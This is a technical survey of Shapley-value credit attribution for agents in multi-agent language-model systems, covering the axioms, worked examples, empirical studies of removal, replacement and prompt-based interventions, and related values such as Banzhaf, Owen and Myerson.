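# Shapley-value attribution in multi-agent language systems, compared with ablation, gradient and trace-based explanation

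## Agents, outcomes and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and people have since used it to split profits, share costs and measure voting power. More recently, researchers have applied it to multi-agent language systems, in which agents that each run on a large language model exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Together the agents produce one outcome, such as a solved programming task or a crash in a simulated market. Researchers call dividing this outcome among the agents or their actions attribution. The Shapley value does this by giving each agent, or each action, a number, so that the numbers add up to the whole.

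### A team and a society

In some of these systems, a developer gives each agent a role, a prompt and a set of tools, and the agents work as a team to write software, search the web or propose a diagnosis. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) studies teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks, including a planning task in the video game Minecraft. In one layout, an orchestrator assigns subtasks, collects the workers' findings and writes the final answer. The developer then has a success rate for the whole team. If it is poor, the orchestrator may have split the work badly, a worker may have misused its tools, or two agents that do well separately may confuse each other. Attribution aims to determine how much of the success rate each agent accounts for and which agent holds the team back.

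Other systems are simulated societies, whose agents have no common task. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) study three of them: an economy that can slide into inflation, a financial market that can crash and a social network that can polarize. They measure risk at every time step of a run and date the extreme event to the first step at which the risk passes a threshold set by domain experts. To find out when the event began, which agents drove it and what types of behaviour contributed to it, they score every action, then add up the scores by time step, agent or type of behaviour.

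Lu and colleagues explain an average over many tasks, so an agent's share describes what it tends to contribute. Tang and colleagues assign shares to the actions in a single run, and each share describes what that action did in that run.

### From a system to a game

To apply the Shapley value, a researcher first has to recast the system as a mathematical game. The players are the units that will receive shares, which are agents in Lu and colleagues' work and actions in Tang and colleagues'. A coalition is any subset of the players that the researcher treats as present. The value function v gives the outcome v(S) for every coalition S when only the members of S are present. In the standard notation, set out in *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), the empty coalition is worth 0.

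Nearly all the empirical content is in the value function, which the analyst has to construct. For a team, Lu and colleagues define v(S) as the mean score, over tasks and the randomness of the models, when only the agents in S take part. For a society, Tang and colleagues replay the actions in S, replace every other action with a safe one chosen by experts, let the simulated world evolve, and measure the risk at the end. The analyst chooses what replaces an absent player, and different choices define different games. A coalition also records only which players are present. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that performance depends heavily on the workflow, on which agents can communicate, and on what happens to intermediate results. The rule for running a reduced team therefore has to specify these as well.

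Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This number depends on S, often heavily. A code reviewer adds nothing to a team with no code to review, but may add a lot to a team that has some. No single coalition is obviously the right one to measure against, so Shapley's solution uses all of them.

Imagine that the players enter an empty room one at a time, and credit each with the change in value at the moment of entry. Do this for every possible order of entry and take each player's average. That average is the Shapley share. As a formula, for n players,

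φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is just the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those who come before, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after, and n! orders altogether.

The order in which agents join a coalition is only a device for the calculation. All agents are present from the start of the actual run, and the joining order is unrelated to who speaks first. An exact calculation requires the value of every coalition, and n agents form 2ⁿ coalitions. Three agents form 8. If four agents each act five times and each action is counted separately, the 20 actions form more than a million coalitions, so beyond small teams researchers estimate the average from a sample.

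### A researcher, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a team of three agents solves programming tasks. A researcher R looks up documentation, a coder C writes the program and a reviewer K corrects it. Let v(S) be the fraction of tasks that a coalition S of these agents solves, with v(C) = 0.4, v(RC) = 0.7, v(CK) = 0.6 and v(RCK) = 1.0. Coalitions without the coder solve no tasks, so their value is 0.

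Three players can join in six orders:

| Joining order | R adds | C adds | K adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, K | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| R, K, C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, R, K | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C, K, R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| K, R, C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| K, C, R | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley share (sum ÷ 6) | 0.183 | 0.683 | 0.133 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. The researcher can join nobody (weight 1/3, adding 0), the coder (1/6, adding 0.3), the reviewer (1/6, adding 0) or both (1/3, adding 0.4). The weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.133 = 0.183.

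The coder's Shapley value of 0.683 is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents can join the team. It is neither the coder's score alone, which is 0.4, nor the probability that the coder was responsible for a particular success. The reviewer's value is only 0.133, although the reviewer adds 0.3 to a working pair, because in half of the orders it joins before the coder and has nothing to review. The formula gives those orders the same weight as the others, though it is debatable whether they are informative about a team that never runs without its coder.

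### Four axioms and one rule

Why average over orders, when one could weigh the coalitions in countless other ways? Shapley wrote down conditions that a division ought to meet and proved that only one rule meets them. Modern accounts usually list four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
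- Dummy, or null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies every share by the same constant.

In the example, the exact shares are 11/60, 41/60 and 8/60, which add up to 1 as efficiency requires. The researcher and the reviewer would receive equal shares if v(CK) were 0.7, the same as v(RC). Neither is a dummy, although neither adds value when it joins only the other.

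Efficiency depends on the convention that the empty coalition is worth 0. In a simulated economy, some inflation risk remains even when every agent takes the safe action, so the shares add up only to the risk above that level. Linearity is the least intuitive of the four properties but the most useful in practice. A success rate is an average over tasks, so an agent's share in the rate is the average of its shares on the individual tasks. This does not work for an investment team's ratio of return to risk, because the ratio for a year is not the average of the weekly ratios.

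Shapley needed only three axioms. As Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* presents it, the original efficiency axiom requires the members of any coalition T that carries the whole game to divide exactly v(T) among themselves. T carries the game if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S. When T includes every player, this is efficiency in the modern sense. Because T can also leave out a player who contributes nothing, it follows that such a player gets 0.

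The proof of uniqueness starts with a simple game for each set T of players, worth 1 when all of T are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of these games, with only one possible set of weights (the joint effects of the corresponding sets). Linearity therefore fixes every share in every game. The average over joining orders satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

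This theorem concerns a rule for all games, while someone who has built one team has only one game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely closes this gap by showing that it is enough to impose the axioms on the games made from the given game by restricting it to some of its players and adding or subtracting the results. The uniqueness claim therefore applies to a single team: given v, only one division satisfies the four axioms. Whether these axioms suit an explanation as well as they suit a payment is disputed.

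### What the shares are for

The most direct use of Shapley values is to identify which agents help or harm a system's results. Lu and colleagues audited a medical team of agents for diagnostic accuracy and ethical behaviour, and found that the two often diverged, with some agents raising accuracy but lowering the ethics score. When they intervened on the counterproductive roles, ethical alignment improved without a loss of accuracy. An agent's importance is therefore always relative to a chosen outcome measure.

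*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to choose which agent's prompt to repair automatically. Its stock-trading team has three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into a bullish, a bearish and a neutral outlook, and a trader that decides. The value of a coalition is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. In each cycle, if the lowest Shapley share is below a threshold, a language model reviews that agent's good and bad calls and adds the lessons to its prompt.

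This procedure assumes, without justification, that the agent with the smallest share is the one most worth improving. A share measures only an agent's current contribution. In the three-agent team above, the procedure would pick the reviewer, which may already be doing everything a reviewer can do. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a different game, in which the players' moves are prompt improvements and the value is how much the improved prompts help the team.

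Shares can also help decide which agents to keep or call. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting each agent's Shapley share, minus the cost of running the agent, before work starts and using that prediction to choose which agents to contact. The shares from finished tasks then train the predictor. Because estimates are noisy and deleting an agent mid-task is hard to undo, the system in *Roles with Rails* (2026) uses credit scores to rank agents and route work to them, but does not let a low score directly trigger the deletion of a validator or the last agent with a needed skill.

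Most of the ambitious work concerns training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a single reward for a team's joint result reinforces both the agent that solved the problem and the agent that got in its way. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 core methods for assigning credit in language-model training up to the end of July 2026, only four of which were built for several agents.

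Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, worked out in theory how Shapley shares could serve as the individual rewards, using a planner, a database agent and an analyst as their example. An agent's share can be negative if the team does better without it, and training would then discourage what the agent did. They add that an agent that duplicates another's work receives close to nothing, but this is true only of whichever of the two joins second, not of the average over all joining orders. If either of two identical agents can produce a result worth 1 alone, each joins first in half of the orders and so receives 0.5.

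SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and its workers, all copies of one model, on a reward with three parts: whether the team's final answer was right, how much the individual agent contributed, and whether its tool calls were valid. In experiments on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, accuracy was 47.0 without individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only, and 50.8 with both.

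The SHARP paper states the Shapley formula but replaces it with a calculation that takes much less compute. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result after masking that worker's part of the run. This requires one comparison per worker and does not average over coalitions. Zhang describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, but the equations in the method's June 2026 version do not support this description. The gains are good evidence that individual credit helps, but they do not show whether the full Shapley average would help more.

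Two other projects do average over coalitions, and both use value functions that can be computed without rerunning the agents. *CASI* (2026) treats a retrieval agent's individual searches as players, recombines their stored results into coalitions and scores each coalition against a frozen snapshot. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider groups that submit a pooled set of claims, and define v(S) as the score of the claims contributed by the members of S. An agent's claims are easy to remove from the pool, but any influence it had on what the others wrote remains. He, Cai and colleagues also show that the agents' incentives depend on the score. If the score is recall, the fraction of true findings that the group reports, then any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, so agents are rewarded for padding. Under the F1 score, which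 also penalizes false claims, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true exceeds half the group's current F1.

The last use is negotiation between agents that each pursue their own reward. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of an escape room, where one agent can pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Without an agreement, neither pulls the lever. Together they can earn a net 9, but neither can earn anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door should therefore give 5.5 of its 10 to the agent at the lever.

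In Shapley-Coop, the agents negotiate such bargains in words. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan will help or harm the others and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, they settle payments based on estimated shares. As written, the estimate is flawed because Hua and colleagues average an agent's contribution over all coalitions but use its contribution to the full group in each one. The average therefore always equals the agent's contribution to the full group. In the escape room, this would give each agent 9 points, 18 in total, when there are only 9 to divide.

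### Other ways to explain an outcome

That formula actually computes a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the outcome when one player is removed from the full group. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in a player's weight, and the Aumann–Shapley value adds up these sensitivities as all players' weights increase together from a baseline to their full values. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this approach for very large simulated societies. In trace-based methods, a person or a language model reads the record of a run and judges which players mattered, without changing anything in the system.

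These methods can disagree about the same run, which raises the question of faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what produced the outcome. Tang and colleagues call their Shapley scores faithful on the basis of the axioms. But the axioms only govern how v is divided, so scores that satisfy them still don't explain the outcome if v is badly chosen. This problem is greatest for emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of the agents and is absent from each agent alone. For example, a polarized network may contain no agent that would have become extreme alone, yet the Shapley value still assigns every agent a score.

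## What it means for an agent to be absent

In a parliament, the voting rules determine the value function, since a group of parties is worth 1 if it has the votes to pass a law and 0 if it does not. A team of language agents has no such rules, and running the full team and measuring its performance gives only one value. The other values in the Shapley formula belong to smaller teams that nobody has built, so an analyst has to build each one or estimate how it would perform. This requires deciding what the players are, what replaces an absent player, and which number counts as the outcome.

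### What counts as a player

Agents are the natural choice of players in a Shapley calculation, but one agent often has several roles and can be absent from only some of them. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which language models of different sizes propose strategies for a task, vote on proposals as a jury and add to a shared memory. An analyst could bar a model from proposing but leave it on the jury. The paper's calculation removes the model from all three roles, so its share reflects its contribution to all of them. A small model with 4 billion parameters received a relatively high share on coding tasks, although the system seldom chose it to carry them out. Its votes and memory entries helped the other models.

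A whole agent is too large a unit for some purposes. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent changes what every later reader of its messages receives, so the deletion measures the value of the agent's presence. But a developer training the agent needs to know the value of a particular message compared with others it could have sent. Using the deletion value instead is harmless at any one decision point, because it adds the same amount to the credit of every alternative, but that amount differs between decision points, which distorts comparisons between agents.

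Players can also be parts of one agent. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) treats the parts of an agent's skill as players and averages only over joining orders that respect the skill's structure. An average over selected orders is still efficient, but it is generally not the Shapley value, because two parts that contribute equally can receive different shares if the permitted orders place them differently.

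### A query in three parts

Lu and colleagues put these decisions into one framework. An attribution query, as they define it, has three parts: an outcome measure, which turns the record of a run into a number; a set of weights, which fixes how much each coalition counts; and an intervention protocol, which specifies what happens to an agent when it is "absent". The score of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(S) × [ ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) ],

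where S is the set of agents that the analyst has already changed and ν(S) is the average outcome with those changes in place. This is the reverse of the usual notation, in which S holds the agents that are present. A positive score here means that changing the agent helps, so a vital agent has a negative score when the change is removal. With Shapley's weights, the removal score is the ordinary Shapley share with a minus sign in front. The coder in the three-agent programming team would score −0.683.

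Lu and colleagues compare four protocols: removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine the removal, running the agent on a different model with the same role and prompt, and giving it a better prompt. They tested all four on PlanCraft (crafting tasks from Minecraft), WorkBench (office work), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). The teams had four or five specialized workers, and every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The workers did not communicate in the independent layout, shared findings with one another in the decentralized layout, dealt only with an orchestrator in the centralized layout, and had both kinds of contact in the hybrid layout. Because the teams were small, Lu and colleagues could evaluate every coalition, using 100 tasks per benchmark and three runs. They used a separate set of 200 tasks to test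 what happened when someone acted on the scores.

To measure how concentrated the scores are, Lu and colleagues divide each agent's absolute score by the total of all absolute scores and compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, scaled so that 1 means equal scores for everyone and 0 means that one agent has everything. The shares in the programming team come out at 0.76. On PlanCraft, with Shapley weights, the results were:

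| Protocol | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In teams with an orchestrator, both kinds of removal concentrate the scores on a few agents, while replacement and prompt optimization spread them more evenly. Part of that even spread may be noise, because the entropy does not account for how large the scores are, and most replacement scores are tiny, with a median size of 0.012 across the four benchmarks. Teams without an orchestrator show no consistent pattern. Removal and replacement give almost the same concentration in the independent layout, while replacement gives more concentrated scores than removal in the decentralized one.

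Removing the orchestrator hurt centralized and hybrid teams much more than running it on a weaker model did. In every such team, the orchestrator had the most negative removal score of all the agents, between −0.16 and −0.34. When Lu and colleagues kept the orchestrator's role but replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, its score generally lay between −0.04 and +0.03.

### Teams that stop without a member

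Removal is the protocol closest to the classical theory, but it is hard to apply to agents that the rest of the system depends on. A centralized team may produce nothing if no agent assigns subtasks or writes the final answer. A common solution is to give any coalition that lacks such an agent a value of 0 without running it.

This convention has a large effect on the shares. Suppose an orchestrator directs four workers, each of whom adds 0.2 to the success rate if the orchestrator is present and nothing if it is not. In a random joining order, each worker comes after the orchestrator half of the time, so each worker's share is 0.1. The orchestrator gets the remaining 0.4, which is half of the 0.8 total, and it would get half with any number of workers.

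Now suppose the developer writes a short script that merges the workers' answers when there is no orchestrator, and that each worker then adds 0.1. A worker's share rises to 0.15 and the orchestrator's falls to 0.2, half of what it was. The full team works exactly as before, because the script runs only when the orchestrator is absent, which never happens in normal use.

Lu and colleagues warn that scoring such coalitions 0 may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. In a side analysis, they avoid this by keeping the essential agent in every coalition and computing shares only for the rest. In the example, each worker would then receive its full 0.2, but the orchestrator would have no share, so the method could not compare it with the other agents.

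Sometimes the zero is a measured result. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder has the tool that edits the solution, so every team without the Coder fails. The Coder's removal score was −0.62 in the independent layout and −0.64 in the decentralized one. Even this zero depends on a design choice, since the designers could have given the Reviewer the same tool. On PlanCraft, too, most of the workers' credit went to the Crafter and the Validator, the two agents with access to all the crafting actions. Removal scores measure permissions as well as skill, so a developer can't use them to tell which agent reasons best.

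*Agent That Matters* found a similar dependence when it applied the approach to MetaGPT, a simulated software company. The Product Manager was a dominant veto player, meaning that no coalition achieved anything without it. The quality assurance engineer added almost nothing or did harm.

HiveMind uses the zero convention. It evaluates a coalition of its stock-trading team only if the coalition contains the trader and an unbroken path to the trader from at least one analyst. Only 49 of the 128 coalitions qualify, and the other 79 get a value of 0. Skipping those 79 and reusing each agent's stored output when the same inputs recur reduces the number of model calls from 448 to 73. Xia and colleagues describe the resulting shares as exact, which is true for a game that defines those 79 values as zero. But a language model with an empty briefing will often still give an answer, so a trader without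 an analyst's report might well trade.

Zero is also an odd floor for the outcome measure, the Sharpe ratio, which is negative when a portfolio earns less than the risk-free rate. In early 2025, the team without prompt optimization had a ratio of −2.78 on Nvidia shares, so a team with no trader, which scores zero by convention, does better. The trader's marginal contribution is the value of whatever coalition it completes, so in a losing period the trader gets much of the blame for losses that bad analysis may have caused. HiveMind may then rewrite the trader's prompt when an analyst's is at fault. A team that never traded would have an undefined Sharpe ratio, not a ratio of zero, because its portfolio would have no volatility.

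Xia and colleagues tested HiveMind's method, Contribution-Guided Online Prompt Optimization (CG-OPO), on four technology stocks in a rising and a falling market, each lasting about three months. In all eight cases, the optimized team earned more or lost less than the same team with fixed prompts. For Meta stock in the rising market, the optimized team returned 13.7% and the fixed-prompt team returned 4.4%. These results are good evidence that rewriting prompts helps. They provide little evidence about whether the Shapley values identified the right agents, because the experiment had no comparison in which the system rewrote a random agent's prompt.

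### Imagining the removal

Running every reduced team takes a lot of computation, so an alternative is to ask a language model what would have happened. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After the normal debate, the method adds one round in which each remaining agent must disregard a named colleague and answer again, and then scores the new answers. Repeating a debate of T rounds without one of its N agents takes a number of tokens that grows with T × N², because each agent reads every other agent's answers in each round, while the number of tokens for the extra round grows only with N.

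In the experiments, teams of three to five agents answered school mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and requests for biographies. One agent in each team ran on the weak model Baichuan2-7B and the others on GPT-3.5. With three agents and general knowledge questions, removing a strong agent lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 66.7% to 56.8%, and the imagined removal gave 52.7%. On the mathematics problems, removing a strong agent from a team of three barely changed accuracy (76.1% against 75.7%), but the imagined removal predicted a rise to 81.1%. Imagined and real removal of a strong agent moved the team's result in the same direction in six of the nine combinations of task and team size. In two of the other three, the real change was less than half a point, so its direction could easily have been chance.

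Cui and colleagues also check agreement by plotting the differences between the two methods, and note that the points lie within the "limits of agreement", which are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Agreement should be judged by the width of these limits, not by whether the points fall inside them. The limits are calculated from the same differences, so about 95% of the points will fall inside whenever the differences are roughly normal, however badly the methods agree.

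A more basic reason for doubt is that telling the others to disregard one agent in the final round does not remove that agent's earlier influence. They have already revised their answers in response to it, and its arguments remain in what they wrote.

Lu and colleagues tested a different version, in which an outside judge reads the messages of the orchestrator and the workers, with each agent labelled as active or removed, and predicts whether the active agents would have succeeded alone. On PlanCraft, the prediction differed from the result of the real run in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the reduced team failed.

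R² measures how well the judge's value for each coalition predicts the measured value. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the judge does no better than giving the average value for every coalition, and a negative number means it does worse. In centralized PlanCraft teams, all four judge models had a negative R², from −11.9 to −39.5. GPT-5.4 did worse than the other three, including the smaller GPT-5-mini. Detailed rubrics, self-criticism and majority votes over several judgements did not consistently improve the results.

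The true values in these teams were low and close together, so a judge that is too optimistic about every coalition can get an R² as low as −39.5 and still put the coalitions in a sensible order. The rank correlations for the same centralized teams were 0.67 to 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order, and two independent sets of real removals on PlanCraft agreed with each other only at 0.76 to 0.86. An error that is the same for every coalition also cancels out of the marginal contributions. But the judges did not always rank coalitions reliably. In hybrid PlanCraft teams, their rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.14, which is close to useless.

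Results varied widely between benchmarks. In centralized BrowseComp-Plus teams, two of the four judges had a positive R². On LiveCodeBench with independent workers, all four had an R² of 0.79 or higher, probably because it is easy to see that a team without its Coder will produce no code. When the agents communicated, the judges gave teams without a Coder far too much credit.

The method is appealing because it is cheap. Judging every coalition on PlanCraft cost $6.70 on average across the layouts, while running them cost $264.47. *Agent That Matters* also found imagined removal unfaithful, but there it used more tokens than real removal. These results are strong evidence against the outside judge. They are less directly relevant to the procedure of Cui and colleagues, in which debaters answer the question again instead of predicting success. Lu and colleagues did not run that procedure in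 its original form.

### Another model in the same role

Model replacement avoids broken teams because every role stays filled. Researchers have used it for the parts of a single agent as well as for whole agents. In *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's work into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Their method, ShapleyFlow, starts with the small model Llama3-8B in all four components and upgrades every subset to a stronger model. The players are the upgrades, and v(S) is the gain in success over the workflow with no upgrades. Four components give only 16 configurations, so the shares are exact.

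The first version of *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defined v(S) as the success rate when only the components in S are "active", although the other components were still running on Llama3-8B. The later version better describes the same experiment in terms of upgrades, and this change in wording affects how readers should interpret the Shapley shares.

In the published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on algebra problems, the workflow solved 21.6% of the problems with Llama3-8B in every component and 84.4% with Claude in every component. The Shapley shares calculated from all 16 scores are 39.8 percentage points for action, 17.7 for reasoning, 3.1 for reflection and 2.1 for planning. Apart from rounding, they add up to the 62.8-point difference between the two workflows. Planning's small share means that Claude's plans helped only slightly more than Llama's. It doesn't show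 that an agent could do without a plan, because every configuration had one. Replacing Llama with Claude in planning alone lowered the success rate to 18.4%.

The shares depend on the choice of tasks as much as on the baseline. Across all the mathematics problems, Claude's action component had a share of 0.442 and its reasoning component 0.131. On tasks that involve operating a computer system, the action component had 0.071 and the reasoning component 0.458.

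Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline by repeating the robot cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of Llama3-8B as the baseline model. The sizes of the shares changed, but 85% of the rankings between pairs of models on a given component stayed the same, with 92% for reasoning and 72% for planning. One such ranking is whether Claude or GPT-4-turbo brings the larger gain in reasoning. This result is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but it does not show that the order of the components within one model would stay the same.

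They also used the shares to recommend mixed workflows, giving each component the model with the highest share for it. The mixture beat every single model in four of the seven domains and tied with the best one in two. In mathematics it solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B in all four components. The share for GPT-4-turbo's action component is an average over workflows that contain only GPT-4-turbo and Llama3-8B, so it cannot be expected to predict how well that component works with a third model's reasoning.

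Lu and colleagues tested how the choice of substitute affects agent rankings in whole teams. Across five replacement models on PlanCraft, the rankings varied, particularly among the low-ranked agents, and a larger substitute was not always better. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as removing the agent. The difference between removal and replacement therefore depends on how capable the substitute is.

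### Better prompts as the intervention

Improving an agent's prompt is also an intervention, and its effect can be very different from that of removing the agent. Lu and colleagues first used GEPA, an automatic optimizer, to rewrite all the agents' prompts together using 100 separate tasks. Their protocol then switches an agent from its old prompt to its new one. Removing the LiveCodeBench Coder lowered performance by more than 0.6 in some layouts, but giving it the new prompt raised performance by only 0.02 to 0.03.

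This counts against HiveMind's reliance on removal shares, which Lu and colleagues tested directly. They gave a new prompt to a single agent and compared ways of selecting that agent. Mean success across the benchmarks and layouts was 44.2% with CG-OPO, 49.1% with Shapley scores for the prompt change itself, and 48.0% with a leave-one-out score for the prompt change. On WorkBench, improving one agent raised success by 11 percentage points with that leave-one-out score and by 4 with CG-OPO. The advantage was smaller and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus, where new prompts generally helped less.

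The comparison is a fair test of which scores predict the effect of a prompt change. It is less useful as advice to a developer, because the matching scores can't be computed until the new prompts exist. By the time the developer knows which agent is most worth improving, the optimizer has already rewritten every agent's prompt, and the developer only has to decide which of the new prompts to use.

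Choosing which agents get new prompts can still be worthwhile. On PlanCraft, a team in which three agents had new prompts did better than one in which every agent did (44.2% against 41.5%) and used 25% fewer tokens, since optimized prompts tend to be long. Removal shares can be computed before any prompt is rewritten, so they remain an option for someone who can optimize only one, and choosing that prompt by removal share did improve on the original team.

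### One medical team and two outcome measures

The third part of a query is the outcome measure. Its influence is clearest in Lu and colleagues' audit of MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation. A primary care doctor sends the case to specialists, a lead physician summarizes their discussion, one reviewer extracts their reasoning for later use, and another checks the result for safety and ethics. Every role initially ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B and measured the change in accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and in the score on 200 medical ethics questions.

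The agents' ranking by diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by ethics score. Replacing the specialists lowered accuracy modestly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement of any role. The safety reviewer was an exception. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08, so its original model helped with both.

Acting on the ethics scores worked as long as the action matched the protocol. With Qwen in the roles of the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reasoning reviewer, the ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and diagnostic accuracy held steady. When Lu and colleagues removed the three lowest-value agents instead of replacing them, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points, so a developer who deleted agents because they appeared to harm the ethics score would have made the system worse.

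The near reversal calls for some caution because a change of 0.01 in accuracy is one question out of 100, so chance could reorder several agents in the accuracy ranking. The improvement is also relative to Qwen, so it could mean that GPT-5-mini handled ethics badly in these roles, or just that Qwen is good at this kind of exam question. It still seems safe to conclude that one ranking cannot serve both purposes, since the specialists' ethics result is much larger than one question, but the exact order of the agents seems unreliable.

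### Relative to a question, but not arbitrary

An orchestrator can be vital under one protocol and nearly worthless under another because the protocols measure the effects of different changes. A developer might want to know whether the team can work without an orchestrator, or whether the orchestrator can run on a cheaper model. These questions have different answers, so for a developer who has one of these changes in mind, the disagreement between scores doesn't mean that they reflect the analyst's choices more than the system. Either score can still be wrong, which the developer can check by making the change and running the team on new tasks. In the comparison of prompt scores, which was a test of this kind, scores for the planned change predicted its effect better than scores for a different one. That would be hard to explain if the scores were arbitrary.

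Under this framework, an analyst cannot call an agent "the most important" without stating what replaced the agent and what was measured. A share of 0.4, for example, is relative to both choices.

The defence is weaker when nobody plans to change anything. Someone who wants to know why a simulated market crashed is asking about a run that is over, so no planned intervention determines the baseline. Lu and colleagues designed their framework to guide changes to a system, so it gives little help here. In the simulations of Tang and colleagues, a second group of experts might choose different safe actions, for example holding shares where the first group had an agent buy them, and the scores would change. There may be no later experiment to show which group was right. The analyst is then free to choose the baseline, and could even use that choice to shift blame from one agent to another. The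 best available protection is to recompute the scores with several reasonable baselines and rely only on the conclusions that hold under all of them.

A developer who plans to replace one agent and leave the rest alone needs to know the effect of that replacement. The Shapley value also averages in the agent's effect on teams where several other agents are missing or different, and the planned change gives no reason to include those teams.

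## Removing one agent or averaging over all teams

The leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N \ {i}), measures the effect of removing agent i from the full group N. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional RL* that this comparison has a weight of only 1/n in the Shapley average over a group of n agents. In a team of five, the other four fifths of the weight goes to comparisons where at least one other agent is also missing.

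### Which teams count

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, gives every coalition of the other agents the same weight. It is agent i's average marginal contribution when each other agent is included or left out by a coin toss. The Shapley value instead gives every coalition size the same total weight, and the two weightings differ more as the group grows. With ten agents, the effect of removing one agent from the full team has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value. Nearly half of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions with four or five of the other nine agents, so the Banzhaf value is a poor guide to a team that always runs complete.

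*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) treats all three scores as semivalues, which are averages of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency.

The Owen value is designed for agents that belong to groups, such as a research department and a coding department. It averages only over the joining orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. This matters when a developer can divide the same work among more or fewer agents. Suppose agents A and B succeed only together, so each has a Shapley share of one half. If the developer splits B's job between two agents, both essential, each of the three agents gets a third, and the total share for B's original job rises to two thirds even though the work is the same. If B's two successors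 form one group, the Owen value leaves A with one half and gives each successor a quarter. The Owen value keeps efficiency but replaces the symmetry axiom with two weaker ones, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls symmetry within unions and symmetry between unions.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of a game altered to reflect who can communicate with whom. If some members of a coalition have no link to the rest, even through other members, the coalition's value becomes the sum of what its separate parts achieve on their own. The Myerson value can therefore reward an agent that only passes messages on. If A and B must work together but can talk only through a relay, each of the three receives a third of the credit. Adding up the parts is questionable when the outcome is a success rate, because two unconnected workers who each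 solve the same half of the tasks would count as a team that solves all of them.

All five scores are linear. They differ on the other axioms:

| Score | Coalitions that count | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Only the full group without i | No | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf | All, with equal weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley | All, with equal total weight for each size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
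| Owen | Part of i's own group, plus all or none of each other group | Yes | Within and between groups | Yes |
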